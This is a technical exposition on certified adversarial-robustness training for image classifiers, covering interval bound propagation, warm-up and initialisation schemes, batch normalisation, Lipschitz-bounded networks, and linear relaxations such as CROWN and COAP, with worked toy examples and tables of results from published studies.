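Up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both ReLUs provably stay off and the bound is exact. Above 0.1, the gap between the bound and the true margin grows in proportion to $\varepsilon - 0.1$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, any network's certified loss equals its clean loss.

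Gowal and colleagues therefore start training at $\varepsilon = 0$ and slowly raise the radius to its target. The network first learns to classify, then has to keep its bounds tight as the radius grows. They concluded from experiments without this schedule that it is necessary. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that IBP training without a long warm-up easily diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution.

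The target radius in training can differ from the test radius. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues got the lowest certified error at test radius 0.1 by training at 0.2, and at test radii 0.2 and 0.3 by training at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, where earlier work had trained at 1.1 times the test radius, Shi and colleagues found that this increase made little difference.

A second schedule controls how much the clean loss counts. Gowal and colleagues minimise

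$$\kappa\,L(x,y) + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{cert}}(x,y),$$

where $L_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified loss and $\kappa$ falls from 1 to ½ during training. This gave networks with better clean accuracy. The mixture itself is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the clean loss can be lower than that. But the clean loss is never negative, so at $\kappa = ½$ the certified loss is at most twice the mixture, and pushing the mixture towards zero still pushes the certified loss towards zero. Shi and colleagues leave out the clean term and get better results on CIFAR-10 with the certified loss alone, which suggests that other parts of the recipe can do its work.

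Minimising such a loose bound can still give a useful network because training changes the network until the bound is no longer loose. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points in the plane and a network with three hidden layers. The intervals are initially far wider than the set of outputs the network can produce, but they tighten around it during training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, IBP gave a certified error of 68.44%, and a far slower verifier, with up to ten minutes per image for its exact stage, lowered this only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, with 55.88% from IBP and 49.98% from the slower verifier.

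### Bounds that explode at the start

Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 3,200 epochs, and a later method that Shi and colleagues use for comparison took 2,000, of which 900 were warm-up. Shi and colleagues traced much of the need for such long training to the way deep-learning software sets the initial weights.

Their argument starts from the rule $r' = |W|\,r$. At initialisation the weights are random and as likely to be positive as negative, so a ReLU halves the width of an interval on average: roughly speaking, half of the range falls below zero. If a layer's neurons have $n$ inputs each, the average width therefore grows from one hidden layer to the next by a factor of

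$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

Standard initialisations make the weights about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, where $n$ is the number of inputs per neuron. This suits ordinary training because terms with random signs mostly cancel, so a sum of $n$ terms is only about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one term. Nothing cancels in $|W|$, where all the signs are positive, so the interval width grows by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$ in each layer. For the widely used Xavier initialisation, the factor is $\sqrt{n}/4$. In the seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues trained, this is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per neuron, 8.5 for one with 1,152, and 45 for the fully connected layer with 32,768. Over the five hidden layers after the first, these factors together widen the average interval more than 100,000-fold.

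To fix this, they draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$. The average absolute weight is then $2/n$, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. But weights this small also shrink the clean signal. Its variance is multiplied by about $\pi/n$ per layer, so in a layer with 1,152 inputs the signal gets about 19 times weaker. No initial scale keeps both the bounds and the signal stable.

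A test with Kaiming initialisation, another standard choice, supports the explanation. Kaiming initialisation has a larger growth factor than Xavier (111 compared with 45 in the widest layer) and gave a higher certified error on CIFAR-10 (68.07% compared with 67.01%).

### Neurons that switch off

The other problem appears during training, because turning neurons off is the easiest way to tighten the bounds. A ReLU that is off over the whole perturbation set outputs zero, so its interval has radius zero. One that is always on passes on its interval at full width, and an unstable one passes on part of it. In the small network, adding a bias of −1.8 to both ReLU inputs turns both neurons off for the whole square, and the bound becomes $c$, which is exact. But neither neuron then responds to any change the attacker can make, and a neuron that is off like this on most inputs contributes little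 to the classifier.

In a CIFAR-10 network that Shi and colleagues trained without batch normalisation, 91% of the ReLUs were always off and only 7% were always on. Shorter warm-ups made the imbalance worse. Adding batch normalisation to every layer lowered the always-off share to 76%, raised the always-on share to 21%, and reduced the certified error from 69.9% to 65.6%. Batch normalisation subtracts a layer's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which moves the intervals back towards zero, so fewer of them are entirely negative. It also restores the strength of the signal. The mean and standard deviation come from the clean images, and once they are fixed, batch normalisation is an affine layer that intervals can pass through.

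Batch normalisation is easy to get wrong in certified training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, a software library and benchmark for certified training, found two errors in published code. Some implementations split batches that were too large for the graphics card and computed the normalisation statistics from each part instead of the whole batch. Others let the statistics change between the clean loss and the robust loss of the same step, so the two losses were computed for slightly different networks.

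Shi and colleagues also add two penalties during warm-up. One keeps the intervals from widening. With $\bar\Delta_i$ for the average interval width in layer $i$, $\bar\Delta_0$ for the width at the input and $m$ hidden layers, it is

$$\frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tau - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\Big), \qquad \tau = 0.5,$$

so a layer adds to the loss only when its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as those at the input. The other penalty compares how much the always-on and always-off neurons contribute to the mean and the variance of each layer, and applies when either ratio falls outside the range from ½ to 2. Both penalties fade to zero as $\varepsilon$ reaches its target, after which only the certified loss remains.

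They then trained the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different parts of the recipe, for 160 epochs each time. The radius increased over 80 of those epochs.

| Parts used | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 57.2% | 69.2% |
| Batch normalisation after every hidden layer | 53.8% | 67.0% |
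| The same, with the new initialisation | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| The same, with both penalties but standard initialisation | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Everything | 51.7% | 65.6% |

Each figure is the mean of five runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points for the certified errors. Batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained, and nearly all of that comes from adding it to the one fully connected hidden layer, where earlier networks left it out. This layer has the most inputs per neuron and hence the largest growth factor. The new initialisation does not help by itself. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker clean signal hurts early in the warm-up, when $\varepsilon$ is small and training is close to ordinary training. The initialisation and the penalties together gain another 0.8 points.

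Mao and colleagues use the same initialisation and warm-up penalty for all the certified training methods they compare, and add an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights because they found that the published settings overfit. With these changes, IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rose to 55.99%, from the 52.85% that Shi and colleagues had reported. Part of that rise must come from the much stronger verifier that Mao and colleagues used, since Shi and colleagues certified with IBP alone.

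### Time per epoch and number of epochs

IBP needs two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centre and one for the radius, so computing the bounds takes about as long as two forward passes. The time does not depend on $\varepsilon$, and there is no step count to choose. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with 7-step PGD. A method from the same year that used a tighter linear relaxation took two minutes. On Shi and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, an epoch took 30 seconds with ordinary training and 55 seconds with IBP.

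Comparing time per epoch makes IBP look faster than it is, because certified training needs more epochs. Shi and colleagues estimated that the 3,200-epoch schedule on CIFAR-10 took about 45 hours on one graphics card, and their own 160-epoch schedule 2.6 hours. If an epoch of 7-step PGD takes eight times as long as an ordinary one, 2.6 hours would be enough for about 40 epochs of adversarial training. With the shorter warm-up, the two approaches take roughly similar amounts of time.

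### Where the method came from

Interval arithmetic is much older than deep learning, and Gowal and colleagues cite a 1958 paper by Teruo Sunaga on its use in numerical analysis. Training a network on a computed guarantee dates from 2017 and 2018. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang derived a bound from a semidefinite relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. Because the bound is differentiable, they could train the network and its certificate together. They proved that no attack of radius 0.1 causes more than 35% test error on their MNIST network. At about the same time, in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter computed a convex shape that contains every output an attacker can reach, and trained on that. These early methods were slow. *A Provable Defense for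 Deep Residual Networks* (2019) reports that they handled networks with at most two convolutional layers.

In 2018, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev started instead from abstract interpretation, a technique from the 1970s for checking computer programs by running them on whole sets of values at once to see what they could do. They treated a neural network as such a program, made the calculation differentiable, and trained with intervals and with a more precise kind of set. Gowal and colleagues kept only the intervals and changed the rest of the procedure. They used cross-entropy on the worst-case logits, merged the last layer into the margins and raised the radius gradually. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified error was 67.96%, compared with 78.22% for the best earlier result they had found using the full radius. They also trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on reduced ImageNet photographs.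 Its certified error at 1/255 was 93.87%, which is poor but lower than the 99.9% error from always predicting the same one of the 1,000 classes.

### Limiting the Lipschitz constant instead

Training can also use a bound obtained by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never changes its output by more than $Kd$. If a margin has constant $K$ with respect to the $\ell_\infty$ distance, it cannot fall by more than $K\varepsilon$ inside the perturbation set, so a clean margin above $K\varepsilon$ proves robustness. A ReLU has constant 1, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, and the product over the layers is a valid constant for the whole network. In the small network both layers have constant 2, so the product is 4 and the margin is at least $c - 4$, slightly worse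 than IBP's $c - 3.6$. The product overestimates the margin's true constant, which is 2. Using 2 would give a bound of $c - 2$, close to the true $c - 1.8$, but the true constant is hard to compute for a large network.

Training can penalise the product, or the designer can choose layers whose constant is 1 whatever the weights, such as layers with orthogonal weight matrices. Training then only has to produce large clean margins, and one ordinary forward pass can certify an input. But orthogonal layers preserve $\ell_2$ distance, which makes them poorly suited to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Shi and colleagues calculate that covering the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.74, and most of that ball consists of changes the attacker may not make. Zhang, Cai and colleagues avoided this mismatch in 2021 with neurons that output the $\ell_\infty$ distance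 between their input and a stored vector, plus a bias. If each input to such a neuron changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so does its output. The same bound therefore holds for every logit, and a clean margin above $2\varepsilon$ certifies the input. They reported a certified error of 64.90% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 800 epochs, against 65.03% for the best run of Shi and colleagues. When Shi and colleagues trained such a network for only 160 epochs, its certified error was 68.44%.

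## Why the two objectives produce different networks

The definitions of shortfall and slack give two identities:

$$\text{adversarial loss} = \text{worst-case loss} - \text{shortfall},$$
$$\text{certified loss} = \text{worst-case loss} + \text{slack}.$$

Gradient descent can reduce either loss by reducing the worst-case loss. It can also reduce the adversarial loss by widening the shortfall between the loss the attack finds and the worst-case loss, as happens in gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting. Similarly, it can reduce the certified loss by tightening the bound, which shrinks the slack.

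A large shortfall leaves a network that looks robust but isn't. A network with a small slack is about as robust as its bound indicates, but most weight settings have loose bounds. Training therefore has to rule out most of them, including many that would fit the data better. The slack acts as a regulariser, which is a loss term that restricts the weights independently of how well they fit the data. The designer doesn't set its strength directly. It tends to grow with $\varepsilon$ and vanishes only when the bounds are exact.

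### Three gradients at the same weights

Take the small network at $c = 2.5$, with output weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ on its two ReLUs. The gradient depends on which loss we differentiate:

| Loss | Margin | Gradient on $w_1$ | Gradient on $w_2$ | Gradient on $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified (IBP) | −1.1 | 1.35 | 1.35 | −0.75 |
| Worst-case, at the corner (0.8, 1) | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Adversarial, attack stuck at the clean point | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |

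The gradient on each weight is the probability of the wrong class at that margin, multiplied by the ReLU's output. For the certified loss, this is 0.75 × 1.8 for both weights, because IBP assumes both ReLUs can reach 1.8 at once. At the true worst corner, only the first ReLU is on, so the gradient is 0.33 × 1.8 on its weight and zero on the other.

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the gradient of the slack, which is 0.75 for $w_1$ and 1.35 for $w_2$. The gradient of the certified loss sums to 2.70 over the two weights, and 2.10 of that comes from the slack.

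The extra gradient helps on this one input. A gradient step with learning rate 0.2 lowers the worst-case loss from 0.403 to 0.233 when taken on the certified loss, to 0.382 on the loss at the corner, and to 0.398 on the loss found by the stuck attack. Shrinking the weights does harm only when the network must also classify an input of the other class.

### Two inputs and three different minimisers

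We add a training point of the other class at $(3, 0)$, again with $\varepsilon = 1$. We keep the first layer fixed and give both ReLUs the same output weight $w$. The network then computes $c - wS$, where $S$ is the sum of the two ReLU outputs. It classifies the first point correctly when $wS < c$ and the second when $wS > c$.

| Point | True range of $S$ | IBP range of $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.2, 0), first class | 0 to 1.8 | 0 to 3.6 |
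| (3, 0), second class | 4 to 8 | 2 to 10 |

The true ranges don't overlap, so with a positive $w$ the network is robust at both points whenever $c/w$ lies between 1.8 and 4. The IBP ranges do overlap, and no threshold separates them. The two certified margins are $c - 3.6w$ and $2w - c$, which add up to $-1.6w$. They can't both be positive, and because cross-entropy is convex in the margin, the average certified loss can't go below $\ln 2$. It reaches $\ln 2$ only at $w = c = 0$, where the network ignores its input. (A negative $w$ does no better.)

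For the adversarial loss, suppose the attack starts from the clean points. It gets stuck at the first and finds the worst case at the second. Here are the average losses over both points for three networks:

| Network | Adversarial loss | Worst-case loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 1$, $c = 1.7$ | **0.132** | 0.420 | 1.297 |
| $w = 1$, $c = 2.9$ | 0.170 | **0.287** | 1.172 |
| $w = 0$, $c = 0$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | **0.693** |

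The network with the lowest adversarial loss is vulnerable at the first point, where its true worst margin is −0.1. The network with the lowest worst-case loss is robust at both points, and the one with the lowest certified loss is useless. Driving the adversarial loss to zero does not remove the vulnerability. If $w$ and $c$ grow together with $c = w$, the adversarial loss tends to zero, but the worst margin at the first point is $-0.8w$, so the worst-case loss grows without limit.

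The example is unfavorable to both methods. Random restarts would keep the attack from getting stuck. Certified training could also succeed if it could change the first layer. A network that ignores $x_2$ and feeds $x_1$ to both ReLUs has exact bounds and easily separates the two points. Ignoring $x_2$ does not hurt classification here because $x_2$ carries no information about the class. On real images, however, the inputs that loosen the bounds may also be useful for classification.

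### Which weights make interval bounds tight

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, worked out what a network has to give up for its IBP bounds to be exact. They began with deep linear networks, which are stacks of linear layers without ReLUs, because the exact output range is then easy to compute. For two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and an input radius of $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, the output radii are

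$$r_{\text{exact}} = |W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon.$$

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so contributions of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. The tightness measure $\tau$ is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP is very loose.

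When both ReLUs in the small network are active, its margin is $c - (x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2)$. The two paths from $x_2$ cancel and both paths from $x_1$ lower the margin, so the exact radius is $2\varepsilon$. The IBP radius is $4\varepsilon$, giving a tightness of 0.5.

A two-layer linear network has exact IBP bounds if and only if all the nonzero-weight paths from any given input to any given output have the same sign. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, as do some others, but it is still very restrictive. Suppose no weight is zero, and brightening one pixel raises the "cat" score and lowers the "dog" score. If brightening a second pixel also raises "cat", it must also lower "dog". For any two inputs and two outputs, three of the signs determine the fourth. In a network with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, only $2d - 1$ of the $d^2$ signs are therefore free, which for $d = 10$ is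 19 out of 100.

Random weights are far from meeting this condition. For two layers with normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues showed that tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the hidden width. At a width of 500 it is about 0.056, so the intervals are typically 18 times too wide. Tightness also falls exponentially with depth, to below 0.0002 for six layers of that width. Multiplying all the weights by a constant scales both radii by the same factor and leaves $\tau$ unchanged. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues, which stops intervals from widening as they pass through the layers, therefore doesn't improve $\tau$.

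Tightness has to come from training instead. For deep linear networks, Mao and colleagues proved that a small gradient descent step on the part of the IBP loss that comes from $\varepsilon$ does not reduce tightness. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that tightness is the same for every input-output pair and that the exact radius is sufficiently less sensitive to the weights than the IBP radius is.

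The experiments on ReLU networks are more convincing. Around a given input, a ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches, so one can compute a local tightness from the neurons that are on. For a small MNIST network this agreed with an exact calculation to within 0.5% at radii up to 0.05, and to within 2.2% at 0.1. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network, training made an enormous difference:

| Training method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy |
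|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

SABR is a hybrid that applies IBP only to a small box around a point found by an adversarial attack. At both radii, tighter networks have lower clean accuracy. The table can't prove that tightness causes the drop in accuracy, since the methods differ in other ways, but the sign condition gives a good reason to expect it.

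At a radius of 2/255, full IBP training makes the bounds tighter than they need to be. A strong verifier certified 57.7% of test images for the SABR network and 51.3% for the IBP network, although the IBP network's bounds were more than four times as tight. In a separate experiment with a three-layer network, the regularisation that produced high tightness reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 but raised it at radii of 0.01 and above.

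### Depth, width and bottlenecks

If IBP training has to make up for the tightness an architecture lacks at the start, deeper networks should lose more of their ability to fit the data. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though more layers ought to make the training data easier to fit. Tightness dropped up to seven layers and rose beyond that, which suggests that regularisation outweighed the added capacity in the deeper networks.

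By contrast, networks fitted the training data better as their width increased from half to 16 times the standard, with diminishing returns. Mao and colleagues conclude that extra width improves certified accuracy in every setting they tested, but in their results for IBP at 8/255, doubling the width slightly lowered test certified accuracy, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

Narrow layers are a particular problem for interval bounds. Suppose the data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A linear layer can compress each input to $k$ numbers, and a second layer can reconstruct it perfectly, but a box around the input becomes wider in the process. For a randomly oriented subspace with $k = 10$, the smallest box around the reconstruction is about 2.5 times as wide as the original, and the box IBP computes is about 6.4 times as wide. The first factor grows like $\sqrt{k}$ and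 the second like $k$. A layer as wide as the input could avoid this widening by copying every coordinate.

### More attack steps also lower the IBP loss

Adversarial training has some effect on the slack. De Palma and colleagues trained seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks on N-FGSM, 5-step PGD and 10-step PGD examples, then computed each network's IBP loss, which had not been used in training. The IBP loss was lower when the attack took more steps. It also fell as the training radius grew for the PGD networks, but rose for the N-FGSM networks, which were prone to catastrophic overfitting in this setting.

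Their explanation is that training against multi-step attacks makes a network more nearly linear within the perturbation set, which tightens the bounds. But linearity alone can't guarantee tight bounds, because even a fully linear network has loose interval bounds when contributions along different paths cancel. The effect is also far too small for certification, since IBP certified 0.00% of test images for every PGD-trained network in the comparison.

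### What the trained networks look like inside

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues examined how many neurons switch on or off within the perturbation set. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, one for each pattern of active neurons, so the input enters a different piece whenever a neuron switches. With many small pieces, the gradient changes often, which makes gradient attacks less reliable and gives a complete verifier more cases to check.

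Researchers took 50 random perturbations of each image and counted the neurons that switched on or off. On MNIST, adversarial and certified training both produced far fewer switching neurons than ordinary training, and certified training produced the fewest. At radius 0.1, the network trained with IBP had about a third as many as the one trained with EDAC, a recent adversarial training method. Sampling can miss some switches, so it gives a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, while interval bounds give an upper bound. For an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the two bounds were 0.97% and 1.26% of all neurons.

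Certified training can therefore reduce the shortfall as well as the slack. On that CIFAR-10 network, IBP alone certified 54.22% of test images, while a complete verifier certified 55.99%. Attacks left 56.10% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage points. For networks trained with PGD, the same verifier certified none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds for each.

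The evidence on inactive neurons is less clear, and sparse activations alone probably don't explain the lower accuracy of certified networks. *CTBENCH* lists sparser activations among the features of these networks, and the previous section described how IBP training switches neurons off to tighten its bounds. But on MNIST at radius 0.1, two hybrid methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, left fewer neurons active than IBP and still had better clean and certified accuracy. At radius 0.3, they left more active than IBP. Across datasets, Mao and colleagues found no consistent pattern, and in some settings certified training left more neurons active than adversarial training.

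Tightness predicts certified accuracy better, at least when $\varepsilon$ is small. At the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lower a method's tightness, the higher its certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii there was no clear relation, and carelessly reducing the regularisation could lower certified accuracy. So the best amount of slack to remove depends on the radius.

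Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Six certified networks all failed certification on the same 93 of 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.1. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the number was 5,206, against an expected 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder than others, whichever of these methods is used.

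### When certified training falls further behind

In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) compared certified and adversarial training broadly and found that certified training had higher clean and robust error on most tasks. To find out what makes a task harder for certified training than for adversarial training, they ran controlled experiments with one certified method, Wong and Kolter's convex outer adversarial polytope (COAP), whose bounds are tighter than IBP's. Most of these experiments used $\ell_2$ perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the change to the input, because the gap between the two kinds of training was larger there.

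Their artificial dataset consists of two concentric spheres in ten dimensions. Each point lies on the inner or the outer sphere with equal probability, and the classifier has to tell which. The difference between the two radii, $\gamma$, is the smallest possible distance between points of different classes. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs on 500 points and tested them on 10,000. They could vary the separation of the classes by changing $\gamma$, which isn't possible with photographs.

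They varied three things:

| What changed | Held fixed | Largest gap in clean error | Largest gap in robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of allowed directions | $\gamma = 20$, $\varepsilon = 5$ | 25 points | 45 points |
| Class separation $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | 30 points | 35 points |
| Radius $\varepsilon$ | $\gamma = 20$ | grew with $\varepsilon$ | grew with $\varepsilon$ |

With $\gamma = 20$, a sphere midway between the two classes is 10 away from every point, so a perfectly robust classifier exists at $\varepsilon = 5$. COAP's failure there is therefore due to its training.

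The first row tests how closely the perturbations line up with the shortest path to the class boundary. The attacker may move the input by up to $\varepsilon$ along any one of $k$ random perpendicular directions. A larger $k$ makes it more likely that one of them points roughly towards the boundary. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 2.5$, the gap grew with $k$ to as much as 15 points in clean error and 5 points in robust error. In the image experiments, the attack could search each line for its worst point, so adversarial training had almost no shortfall. This suggests that slack caused the gap. But adding directions also enlarges the perturbation set, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of alignment from the effect of size.

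On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ perturbations, the gap in robust error grew from 1.6 points at radius 9/255 to 24.4 points at 72/255. The gap doesn't grow with the radius for every method and perturbation set. With $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, COAP's gap fell from 10.3 points at 4/255 to 7.7 points at 8/255, and Shi and colleagues' version of IBP did slightly better than adversarial training at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues also found that pure IBP did slightly better than 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255.

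### Unstable ReLUs as an explanation

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that all three factors act through unstable ReLUs. COAP's relaxation is loose only at these neurons, so it becomes looser as their number grows. If the relaxed set crosses the ideal class boundary, training penalises the network for learning that boundary. The overlapping ranges of $S$ in the two-point example had the same effect.

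The total number of unstable ReLUs over the whole of training rose with the perturbation radius and the number of allowed perturbation directions, and was higher when the classes were closer together. One suggested explanation is that a large radius or a small separation requires a decision boundary with more linear pieces, and that training points lie close to where the pieces meet. Perturbing those points then switches more neurons on or off.

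This evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, because one can't change the number of unstable ReLUs in a network while keeping everything else fixed. The explanation also fits COAP better than IBP. COAP keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs as long as the network stays linear, whereas IBP loses that information at every layer. At the point $(3, 0)$ in the small network, both ReLUs are on throughout the perturbation set, so COAP would find the true minimum of $S$, 4. IBP gives a lower bound of 2, even though neither neuron is unstable.

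## Tighter bounds and why they often train worse

Unlike IBP, a linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs. It bounds each ReLU by straight lines instead of constants, so the bound remains a function of the input until the last step. The resulting bound is usually much tighter than IBP's, yet in many settings training on a tighter bound gives worse networks.

### A triangle around each ReLU

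Suppose the input $z$ of an unstable ReLU lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$. The smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph over that range is a triangle with the sides

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l).$$

Stable ReLUs need no relaxation.

Both ReLUs in the small network have inputs between −2.2 and 1.8, so the upper side of each triangle is $0.45(z + 2.2)$. Adding the two lines gives

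$$0.45(x_1 + x_2 + 2.2) + 0.45(x_1 - x_2 + 2.2) = 0.9\,x_1 + 1.98.$$

The terms in $x_2$ cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. The sum is largest at $x_1 = 0.8$, where it equals 2.7, between the true maximum of 1.8 and IBP's 3.6. With $c = 3$, the linear bound on the margin is 0.3, which certifies the input, while the IBP bound of −0.6 does not. The linear bound is still loose because of the triangles. For example, at the corner $(0.8, 1)$, the second ReLU has input −0.2 and outputs zero, but its triangle allows an output of up to 0.9.

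The linear bound also solves the two-point problem on which IBP training failed. It guarantees that the sum $S$ of the ReLU outputs is at most 2.7 at the first point and at least 4 at the second, so it certifies both points whenever $c/w$ is between 2.7 and 4. Training could then push the certified loss towards zero by scaling up $w$ and $c$ together.

### Carrying the lines back to the input

Deeper networks need a way to combine the lines from many layers. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN, which works backwards from the margin:

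1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU by a line. If its coefficient is negative, use the upper side of the triangle. If it is positive, use a lower line $az$ with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1.
3. Substitute the linear layer that feeds these ReLUs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input remains.

The result is a bound $g \cdot x' + h$ that holds at every point $x'$ of the perturbation set. Its minimum over the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$ is $g \cdot x + h - \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$. In the small network, $g = (-0.9, 0)$ and $h = c - 1.98$, so the minimum is again $c - 2.7$.

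Any slope between 0 and 1 is sound for the lower line. CROWN uses 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and 0 otherwise, because that choice minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. CROWN increased the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with an earlier method whose lower line was parallel to the upper one.

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN must first run the same procedure for the neurons of every earlier layer. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes time proportional to $m^2n^3$, whereas IBP's matrix-vector products take time proportional to $mn^2$. CROWN took about 17 seconds on a single processor core to find the certified radius of one image on the seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer.

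### The same kind of bound from a dual problem

In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter had already derived a similar bound in a different way, starting from the linear program that minimises the margin subject to all the triangle constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a lower bound on the first problem's minimum, so a sound bound doesn't require solving either problem exactly.

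Wong and Kolter showed that a pass much like backpropagation produces feasible dual solutions. The pass multiplies by the transposed weight matrices at linear layers, by 0 at ReLUs that are always off, and by 1 at ReLUs that are always on. At an unstable ReLU, it multiplies positive values by $u/(u-l)$ and negative values by a free number between 0 and 1. This number plays the same role as the slope of CROWN's lower line. Wong and Kolter also set it to $u/(u-l)$, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and the backward pass linear. In the small network, the bound depends only on the upper lines, so this method, COAP, also gives $c - 2.7$.

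Training with COAP is slow because computing $l$ and $u$ takes one pass for every input coordinate and one for every unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter took about five hours to train a small convolutional MNIST network for 100 epochs, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Faster and tighter alternatives

CROWN-IBP uses IBP to find the limits $l$ and $u$ for the hidden neurons, then bounds the margins in a single backward pass with linear bounds. Its computing time grows linearly with depth, not quadratically. In the small network, IBP's limits on the ReLU inputs are exact, so CROWN-IBP also gives $c - 2.7$.

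The semidefinite bound of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang relaxes the choice of which ReLUs are on. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the input only through that choice, so the margin can't fall by more than $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient over all on-off patterns. Finding this maximum means setting each of many variables to 1 or −1, as in MaxCut. The relaxation replaces each variable with a unit vector and each product of two variables with an inner product. This gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. For the small network, the largest gradient norm is 2 and the relaxation gives $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$, so the margin is at least $c - 2.41$.

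| Method | Bound on the sum | Margin bound at $c = 3$ | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.8 | 1.2 | Exponential in the worst case |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 0.59 | Eigenvalue problem, one hidden layer only |
| CROWN and COAP | 2.7 | 0.3 | Backward passes for every layer |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.7 | 0.3 | IBP plus one backward pass for the margins |
| IBP | 3.6 | −0.6 | About two forward passes |

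The semidefinite bound is the tightest here, but it only applies to networks with one fully connected hidden layer, so it can't be used on larger image classifiers. On networks small enough for both methods, Wong and Kolter's training gave lower certified error but higher clean error.

### Tighter relaxations, lower certified accuracy

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. One of the five, hBox, tracks linear dependence exactly through stable neurons and uses intervals at unstable ones. To measure tightness, they plotted the share of images that each relaxation could certify against the radius, using an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way, and computed the area under the curve. The table gives certified accuracy for convolutional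 networks.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| COAP | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |
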